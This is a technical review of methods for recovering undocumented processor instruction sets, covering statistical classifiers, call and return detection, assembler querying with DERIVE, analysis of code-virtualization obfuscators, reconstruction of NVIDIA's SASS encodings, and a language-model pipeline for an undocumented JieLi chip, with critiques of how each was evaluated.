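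The results are better than the baseline, but they come from few files. The cpu_rec corpus has one file per architecture, and only 43 of those architectures have a width in the researchers' table. The best classifiers got 37 of the 43 right (86.0%). For the width itself, the accuracy of 88.0% is 22 out of 25. The 95% confidence interval for that runs from about 70% to 96%, and its lower end is barely above the baseline of 68%. The paper mentions no separate files for choosing the range of lags or the best classifier, so the top figures are probably somewhat optimistic. With one file per architecture, researchers also can't separate the effect of the instruction set from that of the program or the compiler.

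The width test mostly measures whether a classifier can distinguish 16 bits from 32. Of the 25 files, 17 have a width of 32 bits and six have 16. The other two have 24 and 128 bits. Each is the only example of its width, so when it is held out for testing, the training data contains no example of the correct answer. Andreassen and Morrison acknowledge this, but describe it as two failures among 77 architectures when it is two among 25. The best classifiers made only one other mistake.

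Some of the labels also look wrong. The table gives CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU code, a fixed width of 32 bits, but Gai's assembler for recent NVIDIA GPUs produces 128-bit instructions, so whether the label is right depends on which GPU generation the file was compiled for. If the true width is 128 bits, any classifier that answered 32 was wrongly marked correct, and the researchers mislabeled a second 128-bit example in their data. The table also lists RISC-V as fixed at 32 bits, although the same paper says it allows 16-bit instructions. The entry for CLIPPER, an old workstation processor, is 2 to 8 bits, which must mean bytes. One wrong label among 25 changes the accuracy by up to four percentage points.

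Related architectures are a problem here too. Reversing the bytes within each 32-bit instruction does not change the autocorrelation at lags that are multiples of four bytes, so a little-endian MIPS file in the training data is a good guide to a big-endian one.

If the errors were independent, an analyst would get all three answers right about 75% of the time. That is still useful, because there are few plausible widths and byte orders, so the analyst can try the alternatives in the next step.

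### Searching for calls and returns

Pettersen and Morrison's program is based on assumptions like those of Chernov and Troshina, but it searches for the call and return instructions together. It cuts the code into instructions of a given width, then takes the 20 most common values of the opcode bits as candidates for the call and the 10 most common complete instructions as candidates for the return, and tests every pair.

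For each candidate call, the program counts how many of its operands point to an address inside the code. These are the potential calls. It then counts how many of those targets have the candidate return among the few instructions before them, and treats these as valid calls. The Opcode Candidacy Probability Score (OCP-Score) combines the counts:

OCP-Score = (2 × valid calls + potential calls) / (3 × all instructions with the candidate call opcode)

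Valid calls have twice the weight because ordinary jumps also point into the code, but seldom to the start of a function. The score runs from 0 to 1 but, despite its name, is not a probability in the usual sense. If a candidate's operands all point into the code but never to a place after the supposed return, it scores one third.

One test program was an AArch64 (64-bit ARM) version of OpenVPN, a networking program. It contained about 1,600 call instructions, and about 400 of their targets followed a return. If all 1,600 operands pointed into the code, the score would be (2 × 400 + 1,600) / (3 × 1,600), or 0.50. The reported score was 0.478. The researchers tested six programs this way, most of them versions of cURL, a file-transfer program. The scores below include those from Pettersen and Morrison's original preprint.

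| Program | Score of the correct pair | Highest score of a wrong pair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVPN, MIPS | 0.866 | 0.449 |
| OpenVPN, AArch64 | 0.478 | 0.612 |
| cURL, AArch64 | 0.698 | 0.367 |
| cURL, MIPS, as downloaded | not in the top five | 0.389 |
| cURL, MIPS, recompiled | 0.598 | 0.378 |
| cURL, x86-64 | not in the top five | 0.001 |

The correct pair came first in three of the six. In the AArch64 version of OpenVPN, the program found the right call but chose NOP as the return. NOP is an instruction that does nothing, and the compiler had often placed it before functions as padding. Pettersen and Morrison suggest excluding instructions that occur several times in a row, as NOPs usually do.

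The downloaded MIPS version of cURL had only about 40 direct calls, in which the instruction contains the address. Calls can also take the address from a register, in which case their bytes do not show the destination. The return instruction occurred about 200 times, too rarely to be among the candidates. The highest-scoring pair was an ordinary jump and an instruction that loads a register from memory. The researchers then compiled cURL themselves, with options that produce more direct calls, and the correct pair scored highest by a wide margin. Someone with firmware for an unknown processor cannot recompile it this way because they have no compiler for that processor.

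The method failed completely on x86-64 because it assumes fixed-width instructions. With the width set to 32 bits, most of the supposed instructions started or ended in the wrong place. The scores of 0.001 made this failure obvious. The MIPS scores were more misleading, although the top five were so close together, between 0.357 and 0.389, that an experienced analyst would have doubted them.

The seventh program was a small game for Chip8, a simple virtual machine. From its 1,072 bytes, the method produced a call graph, a diagram of which functions call which others. The graph matched one the researchers had drawn from the source code, except that it merged the first five functions into one. The method can only find a function if something calls it. Pettersen and Morrison had used this same game while developing the method, so the match is weak evidence that the method works on other programs.

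All these tests relied on information that someone with an unknown processor would not have. The analyst must supply the program with the instruction width, the lengths of the two opcodes, the byte order, the start and end of the code, the address of the first instruction, and whether calls use absolute or relative addresses. The researchers took these values from file headers, a disassembler and the processors' manuals.

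An analyst could find some of these settings by trial and error. When the researchers tried 17 instruction widths on each of four programs and kept the other settings correct, the true width always gave the highest score. This was true even for the downloaded MIPS version of cURL, where the winning pair was wrong. With absolute addresses, the score also rose sharply when the address of the first instruction was correct. That address had no effect on the score with relative addresses, since a relative call depends only on the distance to its target.

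The length of the call opcode is harder to find this way. The operands of relative calls to nearby functions start with several zeros if the call goes forward and several ones if it goes backward. With an opcode length of eight bits instead of six, the program would treat the two directions as different instructions, and one of them could score higher than the true opcode. On MIPS, the program must check at least the two instructions before each target, because the processor executes one more instruction after a return before it jumps back. Checking many more would make ordinary jumps score almost as high as calls, since most places in a program have a return somewhere before them. Rare instructions can also score highly by chance. An instruction that occurs only once would get a perfect score of 1 if it happened to point just after a return.

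### Why meaning is harder to recover

A guess about a jump or a call is fairly easy to check, because its target is in the same file. A guess about an addition is harder to check, because the operands are usually register numbers and the file does not contain the values those registers will hold. For example, if the designers of MIPS had swapped the codes for addition and exclusive-or, a compiled program would have the same instruction boundaries and call graph.

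An instruction's context gives some clues to what it does. An instruction just before a conditional jump probably prepares the condition, as Chernov and Troshina assumed, but it could be a comparison, a subtraction or a test of one bit. How programs use an instruction can narrow the choice, and so can documentation. The ADF7242's documentation listed the memory addresses of several settings, so Carne searched the firmware for those numbers and found the instruction that puts a constant in a register and the one that uses a register as a memory address. Carne identified addition, subtraction, comparison and some operations on single bits by more guessing and checking.

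To judge such guesses, Carne assumes that code is sensible. For example, it should not write a value to a register and immediately overwrite it, or use dozens of encodings for the same operation. But the ADF7242 broke three of Carne's four such rules because its processor works so closely with the surrounding radio hardware. A growing list of instructions that seem to do nothing also usually means that the analyst has misunderstood them. Carne eventually found the firmware too small for further statistical analysis and began running instructions on the chip.

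People have recovered much of an instruction set from a single program, but usually with information beyond the program's bytes. *[DSCTF 2019] CPU Adventure* (2019) describes how a team in a hacking contest worked out the instruction set of an invented processor in ten hours from one game, with no manual or emulator. The contest's task description, which *Predicting weak RNGs* (2019) reproduces, gave the number of registers and the sizes of the memories. It also gave the address of a server where teams could play the game and watch how it behaved.

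Recent work on undocumented chips has mostly used stronger evidence than bytes alone. Aznarez and Borgogno (2026), in *No Spec, No Problem*, had firmware from an electronic cigarette whose JieLi chip had no public manual, as well as the manufacturer's disassembler. Their program groups instructions with the same name and compares their bits. It assigns bits that never change to the opcode and bits that change with a register's name to that register's field. Without the instruction names, an analyst would not know which instructions to group.

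Aznarez and Borgogno initially used language models for every stage. The models were good at inferring an instruction's meaning from its text but often put fields in the wrong position, so ordinary code now does most of the field placement. In a test on MIPS, the program recovered about 98% of the instructions in a file, and about 91% of the work required no language model. For the JieLi chip, the program produced a working add-on for Ghidra, a standard reverse engineering tool, in two and a half hours with about $25 of computing. The researchers want to replace the disassembler with observations of the processor itself. *InstrSem*, also from 2026, already does something similar by changing an instruction's bits, running the result and recording how the processor's behavior changes.

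## Finding instruction fields by querying an assembler

The bytes in a firmware file are unlabeled, but anyone with an assembler for the processor can make labeled examples by assembling an instruction and reading the bits. Hsieh, Engler and Back (2001) automated this with a program called DERIVE, described in *Reverse-Engineering Instruction Encodings*. They reasoned that almost every processor whose encodings a programmer might need already has an assembler, which must contain those encodings.

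The researchers tried DERIVE on six well-known instruction sets that had manuals. They wanted to avoid copying the encodings out by hand, which is tedious and leads to mistakes. A just-in-time compiler, for example, needs the encodings because it translates a program into machine code while the program is running, when calling an assembler would take too long. An earlier tool, the New Jersey Machine-Code Toolkit, required its users to write down the position of every field, and its developers used an assembler to test these descriptions. DERIVE gets the positions from the assembler, so it also works for a processor that has an assembler but no manual.

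DERIVE's user still has to supply the names of the instructions, their syntax, and the type of each operand, which can be a register, an immediate (a constant) or a label (a named place in the program, used as a jump target). The description is short when instructions share a syntax. The one for SPARC, a processor family from Sun Microsystems, covers 38 instructions with one list of names and two patterns, one for two source registers and one for a register and a constant. It contains no field positions, opcodes or register numbers.

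### Finding a register field

The SPARC instruction `and %g7, %g6, %g1` combines registers %g7 and %g6 bit by bit and puts the result in %g1. To find the field for the destination register, DERIVE keeps %g7 and %g6 fixed and tries all 32 registers in the last place. These are some of the resulting words:

| Last operand | Machine code | Bits 31–30 | Bits 29–25 | Bits 24–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| %g0 | 8009c006 | 10 | 00000 | 0 0000 1001 1100 0000 0000 0110 |
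| %g1 | 8209c006 | 10 | 00001 | 0 0000 1001 1100 0000 0000 0110 |
| %g2 | 8409c006 | 10 | 00010 | 0 0000 1001 1100 0000 0000 0110 |
| %o0 | 9009c006 | 10 | 01000 | 0 0000 1001 1100 0000 0000 0110 |
| %l0 | a009c006 | 10 | 10000 | 0 0000 1001 1100 0000 0000 0110 |

Only bits 25 to 29 change (counting from 0 on the right), so they form the destination field. The handwritten SPARC description for the New Jersey toolkit puts the field in the same place.

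DERIVE finds the changing bits with two masks. The first is the bitwise AND of all 32 words, 8009c006, which marks the bits that are 1 in every word. DERIVE clears those bits in each word and ORs the results to get the second mask, 3e000000, which has ones in bits 25 to 29. Applying the second mask to each word gives the pattern for each register, such as 02000000 for %g1 and 20000000 for %l0, so the user doesn't need to know that %l0 is register number 16.

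The first mask still contains ones that belong to %g7 and %g6. DERIVE repeats the procedure for those two operands and removes their fields, bits 14 to 18 and bits 0 to 4. That leaves the mask 80080000, which marks the bits that must be one in every `and` of two registers.

The list of registers has to be long enough to change every bit of the field, because a bit that never changes looks like part of the opcode. If the user listed only %g0 to %g7 and %o0 to %o7, which are numbers 0 to 15, bit 29 would stay at zero and the field would seem to be four bits wide. Omitting a single register does less harm. The MIPS description printed in the paper omits $f23, one of the 32 floating-point registers, but the other 31 still change all five bits. The field would have the right width, but the output would have no encoding for $f23.

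Bits that are always zero are harder to interpret. In the SPARC example, bits 5 to 12 are zero in every word, and the assembler's output does not show whether the processor requires those zeros or ignores them. A program that only generates machine code can copy the zeros, but someone writing a disassembler would want to know which is the case.

### Constants and jumps

Trying every value is practical for registers, whose fields are usually about five bits wide. A 16-bit constant has 65,536 possible values, so DERIVE tries two constants for each length instead. Both have a 1 as their highest bit, and they differ in every lower bit.

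For example, the MIPS instruction `addi $t2, $s3, 4` is encoded as 226a0004. To test four-bit constants, DERIVE might replace the 4 with 1101 (13) and then 1010 (10). The assembler would encode the resulting instructions as 226a000d and 226a000a, which differ in bits 0, 1 and 2. DERIVE then adds bit 3 to the field, assuming the field has no gaps. Two constants are enough to find all the lower bits because each of those bits is 0 in one constant and 1 in the other.

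DERIVE finds the longest constant that an instruction can hold by increasing the length until the assembler reports an error. It then works back down and solves for the encoding at each length, because some processors encode long and short constants differently. On SPARC, a single 13-bit field holds constants of every length up to 13 bits, but x86 uses separate encodings for two-byte and four-byte memory offsets.

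DERIVE also compares the constant in the assembly text with the number in the field. This shows whether the assembler changed the constant in a simple way, such as dropping the two zero bits at the end of a MIPS jump address.

Relative jumps require another method because the assembler calculates the number in the field from the distance to a label. To check whether a jump is relative, DERIVE writes it twice in a row with the same label. Absolute jumps produce two identical words, while relative jumps produce different words because each jump is a different distance from the label.

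Next, DERIVE looks for the ends of the field. The shortest forward jump sets only the lowest bit. Setting the highest bit with a forward jump could take a label thousands or even millions of instructions away, so DERIVE uses a backward jump. It assumes that the processor stores negative numbers in two's complement, where −1 is a row of ones, so even a short backward jump sets the highest bit. Trying labels at known distances then gives the remaining values in the formula

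target = start + field × step

where start is the address that a jump with a field of 0 leads to, and step is the smallest distance that changes the field.

### The independence assumption and its exceptions

On SPARC, an instruction with three register operands has 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 possible register combinations. DERIVE varies one operand at a time, so it needs only 3 × 32 = 96 instructions. This works only if a field's legal values and their encoding do not depend on the other fields, which is one of four assumptions Hsieh and colleagues make.

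| Assumption | What it makes possible | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| A field's legal values and encoding do not depend on the other fields | Solving for one field at a time | Some ARM and PowerPC instructions |
| An instruction always has the same encoding, whatever comes before or after it | Assembling many instructions in one file | Assemblers that add, remove or reorder instructions, unless the user turns this off |
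| Constants with the same number of bits all fit in the same field | Trying two constants for each length | None listed |
| The assembler changes constants only in simple ways, such as dropping zeros or subtracting a fixed number | Working out the change from a few examples | The x86 scale factor, SPARC's `sethi` and some ARM addressing modes |

The independence assumption applies to the operands of a single instruction. DERIVE can handle bits whose meaning depends on the opcode, as on MIPS, because it solves for each instruction separately.

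On ARM, however, some instructions that add two registers to get a memory address also update the first register, and the two must be different. DERIVE then has to check all register combinations, which takes far longer. The user can also supply a short function that reports whether a combination is legal. The researchers wrote one for PowerPC instructions that load a value and update the address register, because the address register can't also be the destination.

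In these ARM and PowerPC cases, one operand limits which values another can take, but it doesn't change how the assembler encodes them. On x86, the choice of register can change the encoding of the whole instruction. Adding a large constant to %eax, for example, takes five bytes, while adding it to most other registers takes six. DERIVE detects the difference in length and solves for each register separately.

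The x86 scale factor breaks the assumption that instructions encode numbers using only simple changes, such as dropping zeros or subtracting a fixed number. When an x86 processor computes a memory address, it can multiply a register by 1, 2, 4 or 8. The instruction stores the base-2 logarithm of this factor (0, 1, 2 or 3), which those simple changes can't produce, so DERIVE stops and prompts the user for a function that describes the pattern. The user could instead list 1, 2, 4 and 8 as if they were register names, and DERIVE would record the bits for each one without a rule connecting them.

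`sethi` and the ARM addressing modes needed similar functions, probably because they accept only constants that end in zeros. DERIVE treats every constant that fits in a field as legal, so most of the constants it tests on them would cause errors.

### Coverage and errors

DERIVE recovered all of the MIPS, SPARC, Alpha and PowerPC instruction sets and most of ARM and x86. It could not handle some instructions, including those that split an operand between separate groups of bits.

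| Instruction set | Coverage | Run time in minutes | Lines of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS | all | 2.5 | 81 |
| SPARC | all | 4.8 | 97 |
| PowerPC | all | 4.8 | 186 |
| Alpha | all | 6.3 | 104 |
| ARM | most | about 43 | 227 |
| x86 | most | about 240 | 221 |

ARM was slow because of its dependent registers, and x86 because of its many instructions, addressing modes and special encodings. These times are for a computer with two 600 MHz Pentium III processors. Starting the assembler and reading its files took most of the time, so assembling 2,000 instructions together took only about twice as long as assembling one.

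DERIVE covers only the instructions in the user's description, so it would not find one that both the user and the assembler lacked. This could easily have happened with SALC, which Intel left out of the 8086 manual. DERIVE also needs an assembler, and some vendors provide only a disassembler. In that case, engineers can run the queries in the opposite direction by flipping bits in an instruction and reading the disassembler's output.

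To show that the encodings were useful, the researchers put them into the just-in-time compiler of Kaffe, a program that runs Java software. This took about a day and cut the x86 part of the compiler from 2,084 lines to 1,267. They also found a shorter encoding that Kaffe's programmers had overlooked.

Assemblers can be wrong. Hsieh and colleagues list six problems with the GNU assembler and three apparent errors or inconsistencies in books and manuals. For example, the GNU assembler accepted constants too large for SPARC's `ticc` instructions, so the constant's field seemed to overlap another one. DERIVE reported the overlap, and the researchers set the field's width to seven bits by hand.

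An error that caused no visible conflict could remain in the results. The researchers tested DERIVE by using its output to encode instructions and comparing the bits with the assembler's. This test can reveal mistakes in DERIVE's analysis, but not errors in the assembler's own encodings. To catch those errors, they would have had to consult a manual or run the instruction on the processor.

### Learning what instructions do

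DERIVE recovers how `and` is encoded in bits, but not what the instruction does. An earlier system, described in *Reverse Interpretation + Mutation Analysis = Automatic Retargeting* (Collberg, 1997), tried to recover the meaning as well, to make it easier to adapt a compiler to a new processor. The system used the processor's existing C compiler. Its user mainly had to provide the internet address of a machine with that processor and the commands for running the compiler, assembler and linker (the program that combines pieces of machine code into a finished program).

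The system altered pieces of assembly code and ran them to see how the results changed. For example, if a C program that adds 5 and 7 no longer produces 12 after the system deletes an unfamiliar instruction from its assembly code, that instruction is probably involved in the addition. The choice of numbers matters, since a test with 2 and 2 could not distinguish addition from multiplication. Reverse interpretation starts with a known result and looks for instruction meanings that would produce it, whereas an ordinary interpreter uses known meanings to compute the result.

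Collberg's prototype could describe the integer instructions of SPARC, Alpha, MIPS, x86 and VAX. According to Hsieh and colleagues, it took days to work out what an instruction set does, while DERIVE needed minutes to hours for the encodings. They did not compare the two systems on the same computer, but a large difference is plausible because an assembler's output shows the bits directly, while the result of running an instruction can fit many possible meanings. Collberg's system also needed access to the target processor, but DERIVE can run on a different type of computer that has an assembler for the target.

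### Querying tools that hide code

Security researchers have used the same method, choosing the input and studying the output, to investigate code-virtualization tools such as VMProtect and Themida, which translate code into a virtual instruction set. Software companies use these tools to prevent unauthorized use of their programs, and malware authors can use them to get a virtual instruction set without designing one. An analyst who has only the protected program must work backward from very complicated code. But the tools are commercial products, so the analyst can also run them on programs whose instructions are known.

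In *Chosen-Instruction Attack Against Commercial Code Virtualization Obfuscators* (2022), Li, Jia and colleagues ran programs containing a known instruction through each of four commercial obfuscators and examined what replaced that instruction. They compare their method to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, in which an attacker can have any message encrypted and compare it with the result.

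The tools can translate the same instruction in several ways and add irrelevant code, so DERIVE's assumption that an instruction always has the same encoding does not hold, and comparing bits is not enough. Li and colleagues removed as much of the irrelevant code as they could, then checked whether the remainder computed the same thing as the original instruction. This gave them 1,915 verified translation rules.

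They also had to find the translated instruction in a long record of the program's execution. DERIVE similarly has to find the code in the assembler's output file, so it puts a random sequence of bytes on each side of the code. For markers, Li and colleagues used instructions that the tools leave unchanged, and found 760 suitable ones.

The rules are useful beyond the test programs because most malware authors who use this technique rely on commercial tools. Li and colleagues examined 13,512 reports from malware analysis services and found that these tools protected nearly 99% of the virtualized samples. If a new version of a tool translates instructions differently, analysts can repeat the queries.

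## Recovering NVIDIA's instruction encodings from its disassembler

Programmers who want to write machine code for NVIDIA's GPUs cannot use DERIVE, because NVIDIA supplies no assembler for SASS. Its ptxas program translates PTX into SASS, and programmers can read the result with two NVIDIA disassemblers, cuobjdump and nvdisasm, but they have no official tool for turning edited SASS text back into machine code.

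The disassembler is still a good source of evidence, because cuobjdump prints the bits of each instruction next to the text. The sample output in NVIDIA's manual includes `FADD R9, R2, R5`, which adds the floating-point numbers in registers 2 and 5 and puts the sum in register 9. The lower 64 bits of its 128-bit encoding are 0000000502097221 in hexadecimal. The digits 05, 02 and 09 match the register numbers, and the remaining digits, 7221, appear to combine an opcode with a predicate. Most SASS instructions can depend on a predicate, a one-bit register, and predicate 7 is always true. Every instruction in the sample has a 7 in the same place, so the 7 probably means "always execute", like the 1110 at the start of many ARM instructions. To settle such questions, engineers compare many examples, or change the bits and see how the text changes.

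### Assemblers written outside NVIDIA

Programmers want an assembler mainly to make programs faster. In *Decoding CUDA Binary*, Hayes, Hua and colleagues (2019) cite several projects in which programmers beat NVIDIA's compiler by choosing registers and ordering instructions themselves. Other programmers edit compiled programs, for example to clear sensitive data from registers before a program ends. NVIDIA changes its encodings in almost every GPU generation, so independent programmers have written a series of assemblers.

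| Assembler | GPUs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| cudasm, part of Decuda | G8x and G9x | optimizing compiled programs by hand |
| AsFermi | Fermi | writing native code for Fermi |
| MaxAs | Maxwell | very fast matrix multiplication |
| KeplerAs | Kepler | tuning programs for maximum speed |
| TuringAs | Volta and Turing | writing SASS by hand, with embedded Python code |
| CuAssembler | Pascal to Ampere | small edits to compiled programs, and microbenchmarks |

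Decuda is older than NVIDIA's own disassembler. The change history in NVIDIA's *cuobjdump* (2012) begins with a limited release in August 2010, almost a year after Decuda moved to GitHub. Decuda's developer, Wladimir van der Laan, explains in *Cubin Utilities* (2010) that NVIDIA was unwilling to provide any information. Van der Laan therefore compared program files from ptxas and experimented with them until most of the encodings were clear. *Cubin assembler is now available decuda 0.4.0 released* announced an assembler that lacked some instructions but could already produce working programs.

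AsFermi followed in 2011. In the 2012 mailing list thread *GTX 680 (sm_30)*, a user planned to study its source code to see how much work supporting Kepler, the next GPU generation, would take. Gray's *Assembler for NVIDIA Maxwell architecture*, better known as MaxAs, had the greatest influence on later work. *maxDNN* (Lavin, 2015) built on its matrix multiplication code to compute convolutions, the main calculation in image-recognition networks, and reached 96.3% computational efficiency on Maxwell GPUs. KeplerAs, which targets the older Kepler GPUs, came after MaxAs and reuses its code for reading assembly text. In *KeplerAs is opensource now*, Zhang reports matrix multiplication 15% faster than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library.

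These assemblers go out of date quickly. Intel has stopped maintaining MaxAs. HKBU-HPML's *TuringAs* covers two generations, and *CuAssembler*'s documentation lists none newer than Ampere. As of April 2025, the code in CuAssembler's original repository had last changed in April 2023, according to ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. For the Ada and Hopper generations, *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*, from the open-source graphics driver project Mesa, refers readers to encodings that Kuter Dinel generated with a program called nv_isa_solver.

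### Collecting examples by flipping bits

Hayes and colleagues wanted a program that could produce an assembler for each new GPU generation with little manual work. They compiled 31 programs from NVIDIA's samples and from Rodinia, a collection of GPU benchmarks, and used cuobjdump to extract each instruction's assembly text and its binary encoding.

Compilers use only some of the possible options, so some bits never change in compiled programs. The researchers therefore wrote a bit flipper. It makes copies of each known operation, each with a single bit changed, then puts them into a program file and runs the disassembler again. In the FADD example, flipping the lowest bit of the 7 should make the instruction conditional on predicate 6. Zhang and colleagues had used a similar technique for Kepler.

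Some flips turn the instruction into a different operation. The bit flipper adds the new operation to its list and flips that operation's bits too, repeating until the results stop changing.

The disassembler sometimes crashed on an unexpected instruction without producing any output, so the researchers could lose the results for a whole file because of one bad copy. They avoided most crashes by leaving most of the opcode bits unchanged. Disassembling the copies one at a time might have given more complete data, but they considered this unnecessary because the faster method could already reproduce every program they tried. Skipping opcode bits makes it harder to discover instructions, because an instruction would stay unknown if no benchmark uses it and its opcode differs from the known ones in the skipped bits.

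### From the broadest hypothesis to a single field

When the analysis program first processes an operation, it treats every bit as part of the opcode. If a later example of the same operation differs in some bits, the program removes those bits from the opcode.

The program searches for each operand's value. At each bit position, it records the longest sequence of bits that equals that value, including any zeros above it. Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with FFMA, which multiplies two floating-point numbers and adds a third. In their first example, the first operand is R9, so the program looks for 9, or 1001 in binary. In the second, it is R5, so the program looks for 101.

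| Starting bit | Longest match with R9 | Longest match with R5 | Length kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| 19 | 5 bits | none | 0 |
| 59 | 4 bits | none | 0 |

In the first example, the match at bit 2 was ten bits long because the bits above 1001 happened to be zeros. In the second, only eight bits matched, so bit 10 must have been a one and cannot belong to this field. The matches at bits 19 and 59 were coincidences. That leaves the correct answer, an eight-bit field starting at bit 2, which can hold 256 register numbers.

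Flipping bits speeds up this process. If the bit flipper changes bit 2 of the first example, R9 becomes R8. The bits starting at 19 and 59 still contain a 9, so a single flip rules out both coincidences. Flipping bit 10 leaves R9 unchanged, which shows that the field ends at bit 9.

CuAssembler uses linear equations instead. It groups instructions by name and operand types, and treats the encoding as a sum in which each operand has an unknown weight. For the lower 64 bits of the FADD instruction, the sum would be

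0x0000000502097221 = 0x7221 + 9 × 2¹⁶ + 2 × 2²⁴ + 5 × 2³²

where 0x marks a hexadecimal number. The weight 2¹⁶ means that the field for the destination register starts at bit 16. Someone who did not know the encoding would have four unknowns, the constant 0x7221 and the three weights, and could find them from four examples with suitably varied register numbers. A weight shows where a field starts but not where it ends, so this method does not reveal the largest value that a field can hold.

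### Modifiers and operand types

Many SASS instructions have modifiers, which are options that usually follow the instruction's name. Some instructions have a two-bit modifier that selects `.AND`, `.OR` or `.XOR`, because these GPUs have no separate instruction for each logical operation. The analysis program finds the bits that encode a modifier the same way it finds those that encode an opcode. It starts with every bit as a candidate, then removes the bits that vary between examples with the same modifier.

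The order of modifiers can also matter. PSETP combines three predicates in two steps, so `PSETP.AND.OR` applies AND first and `PSETP.OR.AND` applies OR first. The two contain the same modifiers but have different encodings. The program therefore has to treat `.AND` and `.OR` as modifiers of the same type and store separate bits for the first and second positions. The researchers supplied these types themselves.

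An instruction's name alone does not determine its opcode. IADD, which adds integers, can take two registers or a register and a constant, and the two forms have different encodings. Hayes and colleagues treat them as separate operations and count the bits that indicate the operand types as part of the opcode. In later Kepler, Maxwell and Pascal GPUs, the same 19 bits can often hold a constant, an eight-bit register number or a location in the GPU's read-only constant memory. If the program had grouped these forms together, it would have found hardly any consistent pattern.

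Constants need additional rules, as they did in DERIVE. Jump instructions usually store a relative distance, but the disassembler prints an absolute address. Some instructions store a negative number directly, while others store a positive number and set a separate bit for the minus sign. Floating-point constants can lose their lowest bits, since an instruction may have only 19 bits for a number that normally takes 64.

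### Rebuilding existing programs

A second program uses the recovered encodings to write an assembler in C++. To test it, Hayes and colleagues disassemble an existing program, reassemble the text and compare the result with the original. This round-trip test needs no manual, and a single wrong bit fails it. They report that their assembler could reproduce every program they had tried.

However, the published script uses the same programs for the analysis and the test, which makes the test easier to pass. The analyzer keeps only the operand matches that fit every example. If the first register's number had also appeared at bit 19 in every FFMA instruction it analyzed, the assembler would write the number in both places and still reproduce all of those instructions. An operation with only one example would pass automatically, because the assembler would store all its bits as the opcode.

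The test is therefore good at finding bits that no rule explains, such as those in a misinterpreted jump distance. It is weaker evidence that the assembler can encode new combinations of operands and modifiers, which programmers need when editing code. Bit flipping reduces this weakness by creating many combinations that compilers did not produce, but a test on programs left out of the analysis would have been more convincing.

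Projects that used the assemblers to change programs provide some of this missing evidence. One inserted code to protect vulnerable areas of memory. But every project that Hayes and colleagues list shares at least one author with their paper, so none is an independent test.

Even a perfect round trip, like that of Gai's assembler, shows nothing about what the instructions do.

### Changes between GPU generations

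Hayes and colleagues recovered encodings for four GPU generations, from Fermi to Pascal, but had not finished the next one, Volta. NVIDIA identifies versions of its GPUs by a number called the compute capability.

| Generation | Compute capability | Instruction length | Register field | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 2.x | 8 bytes in compiled programs | 6 bits | first generation in the study |
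| Early Kepler | 3.0 | 8 bytes | 6 bits | some new instructions, existing encodings unchanged |
| Later Kepler | 3.2, 3.5, 3.7 | 8 bytes | 8 bits | new encoding for every instruction |
| Maxwell and Pascal | 5.x, 6.x | 8 bytes | 8 bits | another new encoding, with the opcode in the top 12 bits |
| Volta | 7.x | 16 bytes | 8 bits | new encoding, with scheduling information in every instruction |

The later Kepler GPUs let each thread, one of the many copies of a program that run in parallel, use 256 registers instead of 64. Six bits were no longer enough for a register number, so NVIDIA had to rearrange the instruction encodings. The assembly text stayed much the same, so someone recovering the encodings can adapt a program that reads one generation's text to the next with few changes. Some numeric codes also stayed the same between generations, including most of those for special registers,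 which hold values such as a thread's position in its group.

From Kepler to Pascal, some of the 64-bit words in a program are scheduling codes, which specify how long the GPU must wait between instructions. The disassembler prints them only as hexadecimal numbers. On Maxwell and Pascal they have no opcode, so only their position in the program identifies them. Hayes and colleagues split each code into its parts and show the parts next to the instructions they affect, so a programmer can add or remove an instruction without breaking the schedule.

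### Bits that the text leaves out

A round trip can fail even if the assembler is correct, because the disassembler sometimes omits information. CuAssembler's documentation gives the example of `LDG.E R8, [R2.64]`, an Ampere instruction that loads a value from memory. The instruction also uses a register that describes how to cache the data, but nvdisasm does not print the register if it has its default number, so an assembler cannot recover that number from the text. If the 102nd bit of the instruction is one, nvdisasm prints the register in full as `desc[UR4]`, so CuAssembler includes a script that sets this bit before disassembly.

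NVIDIA's disassembler omits defaults from other instructions too. PNF Software's *Reversing Nvidia GPU's SASS code* describes an independent disassembler for GPUs from Volta to Blackwell, which can show these hidden defaults. When it does, the three-number addition `IADD3 R0, R0, R5, RZ` gains two predicate operands and a flag on each source register. PNF Software examined about 1.1 million different instructions to build the disassembler, then compared its output with that of NVIDIA's tools on more than 100 million. The company doesn't report how often the outputs disagreed, but the test covers far more code than the 31 programs of Hayes and colleagues.

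PNF Software is also developing a decompiler, which turns SASS into C-like code. This requires knowing what each instruction does, and the company says it has not worked this out for all of them. For example, its decompiler cannot translate one form of FMNMX, although the disassembler can print it. Mesa's developers compare the encodings in their NVIDIA compiler with nvdisasm, and separately run instructions on a GPU to check what they do.

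### A pipeline with language models for the JieLi chip

Aznarez and Borgogno of Faraday Security also started from a manufacturer's disassembler when they examined the electronic cigarette. Their method differs from that of Hayes and colleagues mainly in that it does not flip bits. Their program works from a finished listing of text and bits, so it can learn only from the instructions in that listing.

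The program has six stages. Ordinary code first groups instructions that seem to have the same encoding. A language model then reads the text of each group and labels the operands, for example as one destination register and two source registers. In the third stage, ordinary code looks for the fields by collecting the instructions whose first operand is register x5, then those with x11 and x19, and finding positions where the bits stay the same within each set. It uses a language model only if the result is ambiguous. This stage can also split a group. One group of load instructions contained two encodings that differed in a single bit, and the instructions used different registers to calculate the memory address.

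The fourth stage adds each result to a description of the whole instruction set and reports conflicts between opcodes. The fifth checks the results and can accept them, repeat a stage or ask a person for help. In a test on LEGv8, a simplified ARM instruction set for teaching, it rejected a jump instruction because the proposed distance field fitted almost none of the examples. The last stage writes a processor description in SLEIGH, Ghidra's language for such descriptions. According to the program's documentation, infobyte's *ISA_recovery*, a language model describes what each instruction does, and the program compiles the description. If compilation fails, the model gets the error message and has up to three attempts to fix the error.

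All the evidence that the program works comes from the company itself. The MIPS test is the most informative evidence because the correct answer was known. But Aznarez and Borgogno do not explain what they counted as recovered, or what went wrong with the remaining 2% or so of the instructions. Language models' training data also probably included many descriptions of MIPS, so the test may overstate how well they can infer the meaning of unfamiliar instructions. This matters less for the fields, because the program found them mostly with ordinary code rather than a language model.

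For the JieLi chip, Aznarez and Borgogno report that the Ghidra add-on compiles, loads, and turns the firmware into readable functions, but they give no accuracy figure. Compiling shows only that the description is valid SLEIGH. A description that confused addition with subtraction would also compile.

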